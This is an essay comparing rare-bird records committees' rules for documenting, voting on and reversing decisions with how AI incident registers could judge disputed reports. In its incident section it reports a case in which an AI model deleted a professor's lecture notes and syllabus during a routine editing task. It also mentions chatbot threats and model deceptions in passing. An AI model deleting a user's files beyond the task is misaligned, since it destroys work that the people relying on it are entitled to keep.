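# Rare-bird records committees as a model for judging disputed AI incident reports

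## What rare-bird committees and AI incident registers each do

A rarities committee, called a records committee in some places, is a panel of expert birdwatchers who use observers' evidence to decide whether a reported rare bird enters the official record of a country or region. An incident register is a public database of reports that an artificial intelligence (AI) system caused or nearly caused harm. Both receive reports of rare events that other people who know the subject doubt. Birdwatchers have had formal procedures for judging such reports for decades, while the people who run AI registers mostly record the claim and leave the decision to the reader.

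An independent panel could perhaps judge disputed AI failures much as a rarities committee judges reports of rare birds. Nobody appears to have published a proposal for such a panel, so the comparison is this report's own. Whether it is sound depends mainly on what a panel can conclude about an event nobody can observe again.

Rare-bird committees judge a file, usually after the bird has gone, and don't go as a group to check the bird themselves. Members of the California Bird Records Committee (CBRC) vote on a "record", which the committee's *Bylaws*, last revised in January 2026, define as the documentation someone submits to prove a bird's identity and presence. The CBRC belongs to the society Western Field Ornithologists and covers California and the sea out to 200 nautical miles.

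In Britain, the finder of a rare bird normally writes the description, and people who come to see the bird afterwards usually don't need to write one, according to the British Trust for Ornithology's *Rare & scarce birds*. So a record may rest largely on one person's account even when many people saw the bird.

### How Britain divides the work

Before 1959, local bird organisations in Britain assessed rare sightings by their own standards. That year the editors of the journal *British Birds* set up a national committee to apply a single standard. According to *SBRC's Aims & Objectives*, the council of the Scottish Ornithologists' Club wanted the club's annual bird report to be accurate, so in 1984 it created a committee to assess unusual records before they were printed. Another motive is scientific. A sighting leaves no specimen for others to examine, and one of the CBRC's stated purposes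 is to give sightings a route to "universal acceptance as valuable scientific data".

The national body is now the British Birds Rarities Committee (BBRC), which describes itself as "the official adjudicator of rare bird records in Britain". It has ten voting members, who normally retire after ten years. When more than one candidate stands for a vacancy, the counties and bird observatories choose between them, and the sitting committee has no say. The BBRC is a documents-only panel in the sense that it judges what people submit and has no legal power to compel further evidence. Birders need not submit their sightings, and although the secretary asks observers and county recorders for missing details, nobody has to answer. The evidence sometimes includes physical material, and the committee has a consultant at the Natural History Museum's site in Tring and another who interprets DNA samples.

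The BBRC handles the whole case for a species already on the main British list. A claimed first for Britain takes longer because two committees review it. The BBRC decides whether the observer identified the bird correctly and, if so, passes the record to the British Ornithologists' Union Records Committee (BOURC), which keeps the British List. According to the British Ornithologists' Union's *What is the BOURC and what does it do?*, BOURC checks the identification again and, in the very rare cases where it disagrees, sends the record back. BOURC spends most of its effort on provenance, meaning whether the bird was wild or had escaped from captivity.

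Doubt about provenance alone can keep a bird off the list. When someone reported a Paddyfield Pipit, BOURC had to ask whether the species could plausibly have reached Britain unaided. Museum specimens and a fresh reading of the literature gave no evidence that it travels long distances, although some old accounts had described it as a migrant, so BOURC left it off the list. BOURC had a different objection to the Mugimaki Flycatcher. It thinks the species could well turn up naturally, but it judged this particular bird too likely to have escaped, and several later memberships of the committee have reviewed the file and agreed.

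Once a species has its first accepted record, the BBRC also assesses the provenance of later records. If most voters doubt that a correctly identified bird was wild, the record goes into an appendix for birds of uncertain origin in the annual report.

Separating these questions would be useful for AI. Suppose a user publishes a conversation in which a chatbot makes threats. The transcript may be authentic even if the user told the chatbot to play a villain. For an AI failure, provenance means whether it arose in real use or in a staged, tested or human-directed event. A panel that treated authenticity and provenance as one question could easily reject a genuine transcript or accept a staged failure as an accident.

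The committees call a record they turn down "not accepted", meaning that the evidence was insufficient. The CBRC's grounds include "identification not established" and "natural occurrence questionable", and an observer who receives either verdict may still have been right.

### What counts as an AI incident

AI registers disagree about what belongs in them, and the main disagreement concerns events in which nothing bad quite happened.

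The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public register meant to prevent repeats of AI failures, as similar databases do in aviation. Its editors' manual, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), defines an AI incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" affecting people, property or the environment, in which an AI system played an important part. The system need not be the only cause.

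The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, defines incidents differently. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) counts an event as an incident only if it causes actual harm to health, to the running of critical infrastructure, to legally protected rights, or to property, communities or the environment. Events that could plausibly lead to such harm, including near misses, are classed as "AI hazards".

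Atherton and McGregor illustrate the difference with a robot that behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power. The AIID counts this as an incident because something outside the system prevented the injury, while the OECD counts it as a hazard. If the robot had detected its own abnormal movement and shut itself down, the AIID would usually not count it at all, because a built-in safeguard had worked.

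Hazards also cover much more than near misses. In November 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM) classed as hazards both a forecast that Germany would lose 800,000 jobs to AI over 15 years and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre components. The AIID's editors normally exclude forecasts. AIM then held about 18,935 incidents and hazards, while the AIID had reached number 1,618 at the end of July, according to Atherton (2026). The gap between those totals does not measure how much either register misses.

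Legislators also differ on whether an incident requires actual harm. The European Union's "serious incident" does, while California's "critical safety incident" also includes certain deceptions by a model that raise the risk of catastrophe. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists the boundary between an incident and a near miss as an unsolved question.

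From here on, "AI incident" has the wider AIID sense, which includes near misses, because people can dispute a near miss as readily as an injury. Near misses are probably harder to judge. A panel would have to establish what happened and then decide what would have happened if the worker had been absent. Rarities committees don't face that second question, because national lists don't include birds that almost arrived.

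### Who collects the reports, and who checks them

Anyone may submit a report to the AIID, and human editors decide whether it describes an event within the database's scope. Atherton and McGregor's governing principle is that the database "does not independently adjudicate every factual claim". Editors signal doubt by adding "reportedly" or "allegedly" to a title, and the manual warns researchers against reading a title as a finding of legal liability or technical causation.

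AIM gathers its material automatically. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service supplies clusters of articles about the same event, and language models sort the clusters into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. If the models classify the articles in a cluster differently, the most common label wins. This vote settles only the label. Three newspapers that repeat one person's story count as three votes, even though they rely on a single witness. The OECD states that it does not independently verify information from outside parties. It also plans to take submissions directly, using the framework of 29 criteria in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025).

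The companies that build and run AI systems have evidence that public registers usually lack, such as logs of what a system received and did. Sidhu and colleagues find that laws and standards typically give these companies the main responsibility for monitoring. But automated monitoring doesn't catch everything. In one analysis they cite of incidents in generative AI cloud services, people reported 38.3% and automated monitors reported the rest. So a lone human witness is a normal source of news about AI failures, as in birdwatching.

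An AIM entry from 9 November 2026 describes one such case. Anthropic's AI model Claude deleted a year's lecture notes and a syllabus belonging to William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, during a routine editing task. The files were later recovered. AIM's automated label was "incident", on the grounds that the harm had already happened even though recovery was possible.

Nobody appears to dispute Baude's experience. But if someone with access to the session had replied that the instructions asked for the deletion, this would be a disputed report, meaning one in which a person with relevant knowledge contests the event, the AI system's involvement, the cause or the provenance. The AIID's editors could attach both accounts and soften the title, but nobody would be responsible for deciding between the accounts.

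### The two errors

Anyone who judges disputed reports can err in two ways, by accepting a false report or by rejecting a true one. A stricter standard of proof reduces the first error and increases the second. How strict the standard should be depends on who each error harms.

In ornithology, a wrongly accepted record misleads everyone who later uses the list to study where birds occur. The best-known British example is the Hastings Rarities, a series of specimens and reports associated with one taxidermist on the south coast between 1892 and 1930. In 1962, after a statistical analysis showed that the records were unlikely to be genuine, ornithologists dropped 29 species and subspecies from the British list. Most have since returned because of later sightings. The false records distorted knowledge of British birds for decades, but better evidence has largely corrected it.

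A false rejection first harms the observer, whose correct claim now carries a committee's doubt. To limit that harm, California's committee, the CBRC, omits observers' names when it publishes records that failed on identification. Science also loses a data point, though often only temporarily. BOURC will reopen a file if new evidence appears, including a pattern of later records, and it recently admitted Ross's Goose and Falcated Duck after reviewing species it had previously kept off. A committee that expects more birds to come can therefore be strict. The CBRC does not accept a record if two of its nine members doubt the identification.

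A wrong decision about an AI incident does more harm than one about a rare bird, and it harms different people. If a panel accepts a false report, the developer or the organisation using the system is blamed for something that did not happen, and regulators or engineers may spend effort on a fault that doesn't exist. If it rejects a true one, the injured person goes without recognition and other users remain exposed to the same failure. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists uses for incident reports that include preventing repeats of past harms, discovering new risks, checking whether safety measures work and pricing insurance. Losing a true report makes each of these harder, and most of the people affected will never have heard of the panel.

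Waiting for a pattern also works less well for AI incidents than for rare birds. A Falcated Duck seen twenty years later belongs to the same species, but an AI product can change substantially while keeping its name, as Atherton and McGregor warn, so later reports may in effect concern a different system. A developer could also present "not accepted" as an acquittal. Birdwatchers have had decades to learn that the phrase means only that the evidence was insufficient, but a panel on AI incidents would have to print that meaning beside every such decision.

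## The written rules: how a rare-bird report is documented and voted on

Because a committee judges a report from the file alone, most of its rules cover what goes into the file, who reads it, and how to prevent later changes to it. California's bylaws set out the whole procedure, and other committees' rules show which parts a committee can choose to do differently.

### What goes into the file

The California Bird Records Committee's *Guidelines for Submission of Written Descriptions* require the species, place, date and observer's name. The most important addition is a detailed description of the bird the observer saw, "not what it should look like". The observer should also compare the bird with similar species and describe the viewing conditions.

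An accurate description can still fit the wrong bird. NW Backyard Birder's *VOE and taking notes* (2012) describes a record of a bird with a yellow throat, an olive head with a yellow eyebrow and crown stripe, pink legs and a short tail. The CBRC thought the description fitted a different species and rejected the record. It accepted the record when it came back with a rough sketch the blogger had made soon after seeing the bird.

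Committees care about when the observer wrote the description. According to NH Bird Records' *How to Document a Rarity*, a guide from New Hampshire, notes made at the time lack the biases that may arise once the observer has opened a field guide or had time to think it over. *Documenting Rarities*, a guide for Pennsylvania, warns that a person who writes with a field guide open may "remember" details they never saw. Trinidad and Tobago's committee, TTBSDC, tells observers always to write the description before consulting a guide. Northern Ireland's committee, NIRBC, asks for a description based on notes made during the observation or very soon afterwards, and would like to receive the record within a month.

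Nobody can check later whether the observer wrote the description before looking at a field guide. Rhode Island's *Report Guidelines* therefore ask which references the observer used and when. Observers can lie, but an honest answer tells reviewers how far to discount a description written after looking at a guide.

The committee can also check a description against the distance, light, optics and viewing time, which limit what the observer could have seen. According to *Documenting Rarities*, committee members who have read descriptions for years develop a sense of which features are visible at a given range. They would probably trust a description less if it included fine feather detail on a distant bird at dusk.

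A photograph helps, but the British Birds Rarities Committee (BBRC) document *Submit a sighting* does not require one. Even with a photograph, the BBRC may need the wing formula (the relative lengths of the flight feathers) of a difficult species, or a description of plumage that the picture doesn't show. It asks observers for as much detail as they can give, but warns them "do not embellish anything". The CBRC asks for photographs as separate files, not pasted into a document, with their original metadata (the information a camera stores with each picture).

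Reports of birds that people mainly hear are harder to judge. The BBRC's general guideline grew out of a 1998 rule for Red-throated Pipits flying overhead. It requires the observer to see the bird well enough to place it in the right family, to know the species already, and to describe three or more calls in full. Northern Ireland's rules also require that someone see the bird well enough to identify its family. A recording, even one made on a phone, lets reviewers hear the call themselves.

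The BBRC also requires the observer to name the species, except for a few pairs of near-identical ones. The committee tests whether the evidence supports that identification, but will not identify a mystery bird for the observer.

### One record's path through the California committee

The review list contains the species that are rare or difficult enough for reports of them to need the committee's decision. In California, a species generally qualifies if people have found it there 50 or fewer times in total, or at most twice a year on average over the previous ten years.

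Under the bylaws of the California Bird Records Committee, the secretary first gives each record a number made from the year of the sighting and a serial number, such as 2026-001. Every description of the same bird gets the same number, so ten accounts of one bird count as one record. The secretary files the original where possible and returns only copies to the observer. If something is unclear, the secretary may ask for more information, but must mark the answers as additions and keep them apart from the first submission, so that later readers can see what the observer wrote before any questions could influence the account.

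Members are under a similar restriction. In 1987 they agreed that anyone with extra information about a record must send it to the secretary and must not add it to the file during voting. The decision is reported in *Digest of the Minutes of the Annual Meetings*, Binford, Bailey and Heindel's summary of the committee's decisions from 1973 to 1995.

The record then goes into circulation, a round in which every voting member examines it and votes. In the first circulation, members may not lobby one another before voting. They may consult anyone outside the committee and discuss the sighting with observers and journal editors.

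Abstaining is not allowed, and in 1975 members voted down a proposal to permit it for lack of knowledge. A member who is merely unsure can still honestly vote "not accept".

A member who votes "not accept" chooses one of four grounds and should explain the choice. The grounds are that the evidence does not establish the identification, that the bird may not have arrived naturally, that an introduced population may not have established itself, or that the date or location is uncertain. On identification, the nine votes lead to one of three results:

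- With no more than one "not accept" vote, the committee accepts the record.
- With two to four, the record recirculates.
- With five or more, the committee does not accept it.

For natural occurrence the committee tolerates one more doubter, so a record passes with two "not accept" votes.

When a record recirculates, every member receives all the earlier votes and comments. Members may now discuss the record before voting, and they should explain their votes, whether or not they accept it. If three circulations produce no decision, they discuss the record at a meeting and vote a fourth time. That vote always settles the record. Two "not accept" votes on identification or on the establishment of a population are enough to defeat it, as are three on natural occurrence or on date and location. A record that splits the members 7–2 on identification in every vote will therefore fail on the fourth.

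Any voting member can ask for another round of voting within a month of a first-round decision. After the second or third round, the request goes to a meeting and needs a motion and a seconder. At its January 2025 meeting, the California Bird Records Committee (2025) sent a Slaty-backed Gull record to a third round after it had failed with four votes for and five against. An Oriental Greenfinch record accepted 8–1 did not get another round because nobody seconded the motion.

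The same minutes show why date and location need a ground of their own, since later reports of a real bird can be unreliable. Observers had reported a Louisiana Waterthrush in San Diego County on 5–9 November 2023, but the committee at first had documentation only for the first day. The reports from 8 November were dubious because some observers had heard a recording that somebody else was playing, and one submitted the calls of a different species. But a report from 9 November was convincing, and members voted 7–1 to keep the full range of dates.

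*The 50th Annual Report of the California Bird Records Committee* (Benson, Birch and Brady 2026) covers decisions on 208 records. Full circulation is slow, so easy cases can go through a shorter process called expedited review. This is limited to selected species that have at least 20 accepted records and are fairly simple to identify from good photographs, video or sound recordings. The secretary sends members a batch of records, the chair can remove any doubtful ones, and members have two weeks to object. A single member with detailed comments can send a record back to ordinary voting.

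Members who don't respond to a batch are counted as accepting everything in it, which is odd in a committee that bans abstention. The secretary must confirm that they received the batch, but they may never have opened it. Batches are restricted to clear evidence of easily identified species, which probably keeps the damage small.

The bylaws also cover published records whose documentation is missing, such as a specimen that an authoritative source described but that no longer exists. Members can accept such a record at a meeting if all, or all but one, of those present agree. It then counts as "statistically accepted", and the committee must state, wherever it uses the record, that nobody reviewed it in the normal way. Users of the data can then tell these records from those whose evidence the members examined.

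### The arithmetic of nine votes

Suppose that each of the nine members accepts the identification with probability *p*, independently of the others. The record passes the first round if all nine accept or if exactly one does not:

P(accepted) = *p*⁹ + 9*p*⁸(1 − *p*)

At *p* = 0.9, each of the two terms is about 0.387, so their sum is about 0.77. The same method gives the chances of the other results.

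| Chance that each member accepts | Accepted | Recirculated | Not accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.07 | under 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.001 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

Under this rule, a record that would persuade seven experts in ten has only a one-in-five chance of passing on the first circulation and will most likely be circulated again. If members voted afresh each time with the same probability, it would be accepted about half the time over the four circulations. Real members don't vote afresh, because they remember the file and have read their colleagues' comments.

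At the 2025 meeting, members discussed growing from nine voters to twelve, and most thought a record should still need the votes of all, or all but one. If each member independently votes to accept a record with probability *p* = 0.9, this change would cut its chance of passing the first round from 0.77 to 0.66. The members put the decision off for a year.

The members' votes are probably not independent, even in the first round. All nine read the same file, so a photograph with misleading colours can mislead them all. They have probably learned from many of the same books, and several may know the observer. In an extreme case, all nine accept nine files out of ten and all nine reject the tenth. Each member still accepts with probability 0.9, but the chance of outright failure is 0.1, about a hundred times the figure in the table. Dependence can also lower the chance of passing. If half the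 files are so good that everyone accepts them, and each member independently accepts each of the others with probability 0.8, the average is again 0.9, but only 72% of the files pass.

A more serious limit is that the probability *p* describes how members vote, not whether the observer identified the bird correctly. Nine members can catch one another's mistakes in reading a file, but if the observer misremembered the bird, they all start from the same false description. *The 49th Annual Report of the California Bird Records Committee*, by Benson, Garrett and Mutchler, covers 163 records, of which the CBRC endorsed 139, but we cannot tell from the votes how many of those 139 identifications were right.

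### Stricter and looser thresholds

The Minnesota Ornithologists' Union Records Committee requires more agreement for rarer species. Seven members vote on most records. Five must accept a record of a "casual" species, and six must accept a record of an "accidental" one, which is rarer. For a possible first state record, three alternates join the vote and nine of the ten must accept it. The same threshold applies to a special class of accidental species.

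Malaysia's committee has up to ten voting members. The Malaysian Nature Society's *Operational Guidelines* normally require at least eight votes in favour of a record and none against. One vote against puts the record on hold, and two defeat it. In Northern Ireland, two votes of "not proven" are also enough to block a record, and every member must vote. Cambridgeshire's county committee in England has five members and normally accepts a record on four votes.

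The next table applies the earlier assumption to these rules: members vote independently, and each accepts with probability 0.9.

| Committee and question | "Accept" votes needed | Chance of passing the first vote |
|---|---|---|
| California, identification | 8 of 9 | 0.77 |
| California, natural occurrence | 7 of 9 | 0.95 |
| Minnesota, casual species | 5 of 7 | 0.97 |
| Minnesota, accidental species | 6 of 7 | 0.85 |
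| Minnesota, possible first state record | 9 of 10 | 0.74 |
| Cambridgeshire | 4 of 5 | 0.92 |
| Malaysia, if every other vote is a rejection | 10 of 10 | 0.35 |

The Malaysian figure makes that committee look stricter than it is. Its members can abstain, or vote "KIV" (keep in view) when they have researched the question and still can't decide. This lets them wait without rejecting the report, whereas an unsure member in California has to vote "not accept".

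Bayes' rule gives a reason to be stricter about rarer species. The odds that a report is right equal the odds before reading the description multiplied by the strength of the evidence in it. Suppose someone who saw the rare bird is 20 times as likely to write a given description as someone who mistook a common bird for it. If genuine and mistaken reports of the species are equally frequent, the odds that this report is right are 20 to 1, or about 95%. If mistaken reports are 20 times as frequent as genuine ones, the odds are only even, or 50%. These numbers are invented, but in general, the more mistaken reports there are for each genuine one, the stronger the description must be to reach the same odds.

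Minnesota's committee requires more votes to accept a record of a rarer species, while Cambridgeshire's tells each member to demand more certainty. A committee that did both would count rarity twice and might unintentionally reject good records of very rare birds.

An appendix to the constitution of the British Birds Rarities Committee (BBRC) sets special criteria for the first British record of a species. They are meant to make the claim "totally robust" before it goes to the British Ornithologists' Union Records Committee (BOURC). BOURC circulates each file until it has at least seven votes, according to the British Ornithologists' Union. The total can exceed the number of seats because the membership sometimes changes while a file is open. The BBRC's chair always sits on BOURC but doesn't normally vote in the BBRC, which avoids giving one person two votes on the same bird.

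Committees differ even more on provenance. Suppose all members agree on a bird's species, but a third suspect that it escaped from captivity. In California, three such votes out of nine defeat the record in the final round. In Minnesota, a simple majority of ten voters decides, so the record is accepted. Malaysia leaves a bird off its main list only if 75% of members think it probably or certainly escaped. The burden of proof therefore falls on the bird's supporters in California and on its doubters in Malaysia. A panel that suspected someone of staging an AI failure would also have to decide which side bears the burden of proof.

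### What should convince a single member

The voting thresholds don't specify how sure each voter should be. In Northern Ireland, the evidence should establish the identification "beyond reasonable doubt". In Cambridgeshire, a person who doesn't know the observer should find the claim "far more likely" to be correct than not. All About Birds' *What should I do to report a rare bird?*, from the Cornell Lab of Ornithology, describes a rejection as a finding that there is "at least a remote chance" the bird was something else. Read literally, that standard would exclude almost every report. The guide states the preference behind it, which is to lose some genuine sightings rather than admit false ones.

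Under California's bylaws, the criteria for a vote are "an individual matter", so members share no common standard. The voting rule partly makes up for this. It takes two members to defeat a record, so the second most demanding voter in effect sets the committee's standard. In Malaysia one voter can hold up a record, while in Minnesota it takes three to hold up a record of a casual species. None of the phrases in the rules comes with a percentage, and two committees with the same wording could apply quite different standards because their voting rules differ.

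The committees are also uneasy about judging records by the observer's reputation. In 1973 the CBRC's members agreed to put less weight on the observer's qualifications and more on the evidence. The committee's current bylaws still let a member scrutinize records from "single or untrustworthy observers" especially closely. Northern Ireland's committee says that its decisions are not an assessment of the observer, but that the observer's experience sometimes informs them. If a rare bird was heard singing but nobody recorded the song, the BBRC treats the observer's previous experience as especially important.

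The records with the least other evidence, which are the hardest to check, therefore depend most on what reviewers think of the observer. This is sensible up to a point, since an expert is probably less likely to confuse two songs. But a good test in these cases is to consider how the record would read to Cambridgeshire's imagined reader, who has never met the observer.

### Who votes, and on whose birds

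California's voting members serve three-year terms, and three seats come up for election each year. After one full term, a member must stand down until the next annual meeting. Sitting members nominate and elect the new ones, unlike at the BBRC. Members may not take payment for the work. Minnesota's members may serve six years in a row and must then take at least one year off, though the chair has no term limit.

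Letting members choose their successors risks bringing the same people back repeatedly. In January 2025, after criticism of the committee's lack of diversity, California's members voted 8–0 to make retiring members wait an extra year before returning. The bylaws as revised in January 2026 still have the shorter wait. Members also considered taking formal nominations from the wider birding community, but nobody proposed a rule. They agreed to make more effort to ask outsiders to suggest candidates.

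The bylaws contain no rule on conflicts of interest in voting, and the ban on abstention has no exception for a member's own bird. Members presumably vote on their own birds fairly often, because in 1980 they agreed that they should feel obliged to submit every review-list bird they see. One guaranteed "accept" vote directly affects the result only modestly, raising the chance of passing the first round from 0.77 to 0.81 if the other eight members each accept with probability 0.9. The bigger worry is that members may hesitate to doubt a colleague's report, which they can recognize because the CBRC circulates observers' names with the file.

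In Minnesota, a committee member who helped find the bird does not vote on the report, and an alternate votes instead. If too many members were at the sighting, the chair appoints former members. In Cambridgeshire, the secretary consults the county recorder and the other members about a record submitted by a committee member, and may bring in someone from outside the committee.

### Withdrawing, reopening and reversing

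In 1984, the California committee adopted a rule that an observer cannot retract a record once it has begun to circulate. An observer who has second thoughts can submit them, even if they refute the claim, and they go into the file as new evidence. The current round finishes, and the record then circulates again under the same number unless the committee has already rejected it.

Malaysia does the opposite and lets an observer withdraw an accepted record at any time without giving a reason. The secretary should try to find out whether the committee misjudged the record, and if there were several observers, all of them must support the withdrawal. The Californian rule seems better for a disputed report. An observer may withdraw a correct claim out of embarrassment or under pressure from others, and if they give no reason, nobody can distinguish this from an honest correction.

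The CBRC's rules make it easier to reverse a decision to accept a record than a decision not to accept one. Any member can ask in writing for a new review of an accepted record, and a simple majority at the annual meeting grants it. Overturning the acceptance then takes five "not accept" votes out of nine. Anyone may resubmit a record that the committee did not accept, but only with "new and substantial documentary evidence", as judged by a majority of those voting at the annual meeting. Reversing a decision on identification then takes at least eight votes to accept out of nine, while reversing one on natural occurrence takes at least seven.

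Suppose the nine members reread an old file and vote 5–4 in its favour. Their predecessors' decision stands, whether it was to accept or reject, so the same evidence and the same voters can produce opposite entries in the official record. Malaysia's rule also protects earlier acceptances. Two rejections defeat a new record, but overturning one that has been accepted and published takes a 75% vote.

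The argument for the reversal rule is that people who use the list need to know it won't change with every election. But the rule also protects any false records that the strict first vote failed to keep out. The CBRC does reconsider records when knowledge improves. In 2025 it pulled three Winter Wren records from a forthcoming report because members thought the committee had judged them wrongly, while two researchers were still working on how to identify the species. A committee can reconsider a record this way only if it has kept the original evidence.

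Committees also restrict what counts as new information when a record is resubmitted. Northern Ireland's committee compares the resubmission with the original and admits only information that the observer overlooked the first time. It excludes details that contradict the original, sketches made several weeks later, and anything the observer has since learned about the species. Malaysia's committee also excludes late drawings and later experience, and it will not reconsider a record for a third party who refuses to put the objection in writing or insists on anonymity.

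The date someone made the evidence matters, not the date the committee received it. The sketch that NW Backyard Birder sent to the California committee arrived after the first decision, but it had been drawn soon after the sighting. A better drawing made from memory a month later would have been worth much less.

BOURC makes one exception to its demand for new evidence. Every five years it reviews the species in Category D, which holds birds that may not have arrived naturally, so nobody has to remember to bring back a doubtful case.

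### Who may see the votes

The California committee is the most open of these. It permanently keeps the original records, votes and comments. Its secretary or chair must give anyone who asks the appropriate evidence on any decided record, including the members' comments. An outsider can therefore see what persuaded the members and judge whether an objection was sound.

In Northern Ireland the votes are "strictly confidential". Malaysia's committee also keeps individual votes and comments secret, although it can give the observer a summary of the reasons. Reviewers and observers may well know each other, and secrecy may let a member write more frankly about a friend's mistake. But it also keeps observers from responding to any reasons they aren't shown.

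Virginia's committee, VARCOM, compromises by giving researchers the reviewers' comments without the reviewers' names. Researchers can then assess each argument, but they can't tell whether one reviewer repeatedly rejects the same person's reports.

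## Published decisions: which bird reports are rejected, and why

Rarities committees accept most of the records they receive. According to Benson and colleagues, the California Bird Records Committee (CBRC) accepted 178 of the 208 records in its 50th annual report, or 86%. It rejected 27 because the evidence did not establish the identification, and two because members doubted that the bird had arrived naturally. The remaining record is probably a Siberian Pipit, because the text gives 22 accepted records of that species and the table gives 23.

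The British Birds Rarities Committee (BBRC) lists accepted records by species in its *Report on rare birds in Great Britain in 2023* (2024), introduced by Paul French, then the chair. An appendix gives the species, place and date of each record the committee found "Not Proven", but not the reasons. The appendix has 57 entries from 2023 and 25 from earlier years, the oldest a Broad-billed Sandpiper reported in 1958. The BBRC's acceptance rate was about 85%, according to figures from the 1980s and 2004.

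Other committees' rates can be higher or lower. Carpenter and Leopold's *Texas Bird Records Committee Report for 2024* gives a rate of 93%, and Birds New Zealand's *2024 RAC Report* (2025) gives 75%.

| Committee and report | Records decided | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, 47th report | 177 | 151 | 85% |
| California, 48th report | 161 | 129 | 80% |
| California, 49th report | 163 | 139 | 85% |
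| California, 50th report | 208 | 178 | 86% |
| Texas, 2024 | 171 | 159 | 93% |
| New Zealand, 2024 | 113 | 85 | 75% |

The acceptance rate depends on what people submit and which old files a committee reopens, so a lower rate doesn't necessarily mean a stricter committee. In California's 50th report, 13 of the 27 identification failures were Siberian Pipits. Taxonomists had recently separated that species from the American Pipit, so the committee went back through reports from as early as 1989, many with thin documentation. Without the pipits, California's acceptance rate would have been 91%.

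A single bird can also have both a rejected and an accepted record. Members would not accept a goose at Arcata as a Taiga Bean-Goose, because some of its features fitted the Tundra Bean-Goose better. They then accepted it, under a second record number, as either a Taiga or a Tundra Bean-Goose. A panel on AI incidents could likewise accept that an AI system deleted someone's files without accepting the reported explanation.

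### What nobody can tell from an acceptance rate

Let *g* be the share of submitted records that are genuine, *a* the chance that the committee accepts a genuine record, and *b* the chance that it accepts a mistaken one. Then:

share accepted = *ga* + (1 − *g*)*b*

The annual reports give the overall acceptance rate, but the share of records that are genuine and the rates at which the committee accepts genuine and mistaken ones are all unknown. Suppose 95% of records are genuine, and the committee accepts 90% of the genuine ones and 10% of the mistaken ones. It will accept 86% overall, and about two thirds of the records it rejects will be genuine. If instead 80% are genuine, and the committee accepts 98% of those and 38% of the mistaken ones, the overall rate is again 86%, but only about one in nine rejected records is genuine, and nearly 9% of the accepted records are mistaken.

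These numbers are invented, but the committees acknowledge the problem. Benson and colleagues write that "some or even many" of the old Siberian Pipit reports may have been correct. Peter Grant, who chaired the BBRC from 1976 to 1986, estimated that it wrongly accepted about 2% of records and wrongly rejected about 5%. He had no independent check on which reports were correct.

The rates also leave out birds that nobody submitted. *Update to Rare Birds of California* (Tietz and McCaskie 2025) lists 35 accepted records of the Black-bellied Whistling-Duck, nine not accepted, and eight that the committee never received or never reviewed. The usual acceptance rate is 35 out of 44, or 80%. If the other eight are included, the committee has accepted 67% of the known reports, and there may be other birds that nobody noticed.

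Some observers submit reports decades late. A report of a Cape May Warbler seen on Santa Rosa Island in October 1974 reached the CBRC only when two authors wanted to include the sighting in a book on the birds of the Channel Islands. The description was good, and the committee accepted the record. Until then, the sighting was missing from the official list.

It's hard to say which way non-submission biases the rates. Observers with weak evidence may not submit their records, which would raise the acceptance rate. But observers with excellent photographs may assume that somebody else has sent the record in, which would lower it.

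### When a description fits more than one species

On 16 October 2024, someone reported an Upland Sandpiper in California's Panoche Valley. The California Bird Records Committee (CBRC) did not accept the report because the brief description did not rule out other shorebirds, notably yellowlegs. The observer may well have been right, but yellowlegs are much more likely in California, where they are common and only 37 Upland Sandpipers have been accepted.

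Good photographs don't always settle an identification. A records committee rejected a report of a Winter Wren photographed at Dry Creek in January 2024 because the photographs did not conclusively rule out the very similar Pacific Wren. The most useful evidence for telling the two apart is a clear recording of their calls, and this bird apparently stayed silent. Disputes about AI could easily have the same problem, since a screenshot may clearly show a chatbot's reply but not the earlier instructions that would explain it.

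A report can also be rejected even when the description fits the claimed species. Most CBRC members thought a brief sighting of a Black-billed Cuckoo was inadequate, although the description was consistent with an adult. Nearly all the state's previous records were of young birds in their first autumn, and there had been none since 2008. The members in effect demanded more evidence because the claim was less likely to begin with.

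This makes unusual individuals harder to accept. No member supported a bird claimed as California's first Common Gull, whose features overlapped with those of the local Short-billed Gull. Benson and colleagues expect the first one the committee accepts will probably be a "stereotypical example" of the species. If so, a slightly odd-looking Common Gull has little chance of being accepted, and people who study the accepted records will think the species varies less than it does.

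Experts can also disagree about the same file. The BBRC accepted the identification of a Trindade Petrel, a seabird, after two long circulations, but the British Ornithologists' Union Records Committee (BOURC) disagreed and sent the record back to the BBRC for another vote.

### One observer and no second look

On 30 January 2024, an experienced birder on a plane taxiing at Oakland airport briefly saw what looked like a Snowy Owl. The observer quickly told local birders, but nobody found the bird again. Most CBRC members were uncomfortable with such a short sighting in a winter when few Snowy Owls had moved south. The nearest other record was in Washington state, and the committee had accepted only four in California in 25 years. Members were less worried about confusion with a similar owl, because the species is highly distinctive.

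A failed search for the bird counts more heavily against a report when searchers would have been likely to find a real one. Suppose they would find a real owl with probability *r*, and would never find one that wasn't there. A failed search then multiplies the odds that the owl was real by 1 − *r*. If *r* is 0.8, the odds fall to a fifth of what they were. If it is 0.1, they fall by only a tenth. The failed search at Oakland was probably weak evidence, because birders can't wander around an airfield and an owl can fly off. The brevity of the sighting and the species' rarity in California were better reasons for doubt.

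The CBRC does accept some records on one person's written account. It accepted a male Golden-winged Warbler on San Clemente Island in June 2024 on only one observer's documentation, without a photograph or recording. California already had 92 accepted individuals of that species, so the report needed less support than a report of an owl at Oakland.

British birders have argued for decades about whether the BBRC judges the observer as well as the report. In 1998 the committee said it was "very cautious about observers with a high proportion of single-observer records". It recognised that some people find more birds alone because of geography and social circumstances, but it watched for patterns and regularly reviewed those observers' past records.

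Ian Wallace, a former BBRC chair, believed the committee kept a blacklist. Alan Vittery, who lived in a remote part of northern Scotland, said the BBRC had told him it would not consider any of his single-observer records without a photograph. The committee declined his invitation to reply in public. Graham Bell, another former member, objected that competent birders remain competent when they move somewhere with few other birders.

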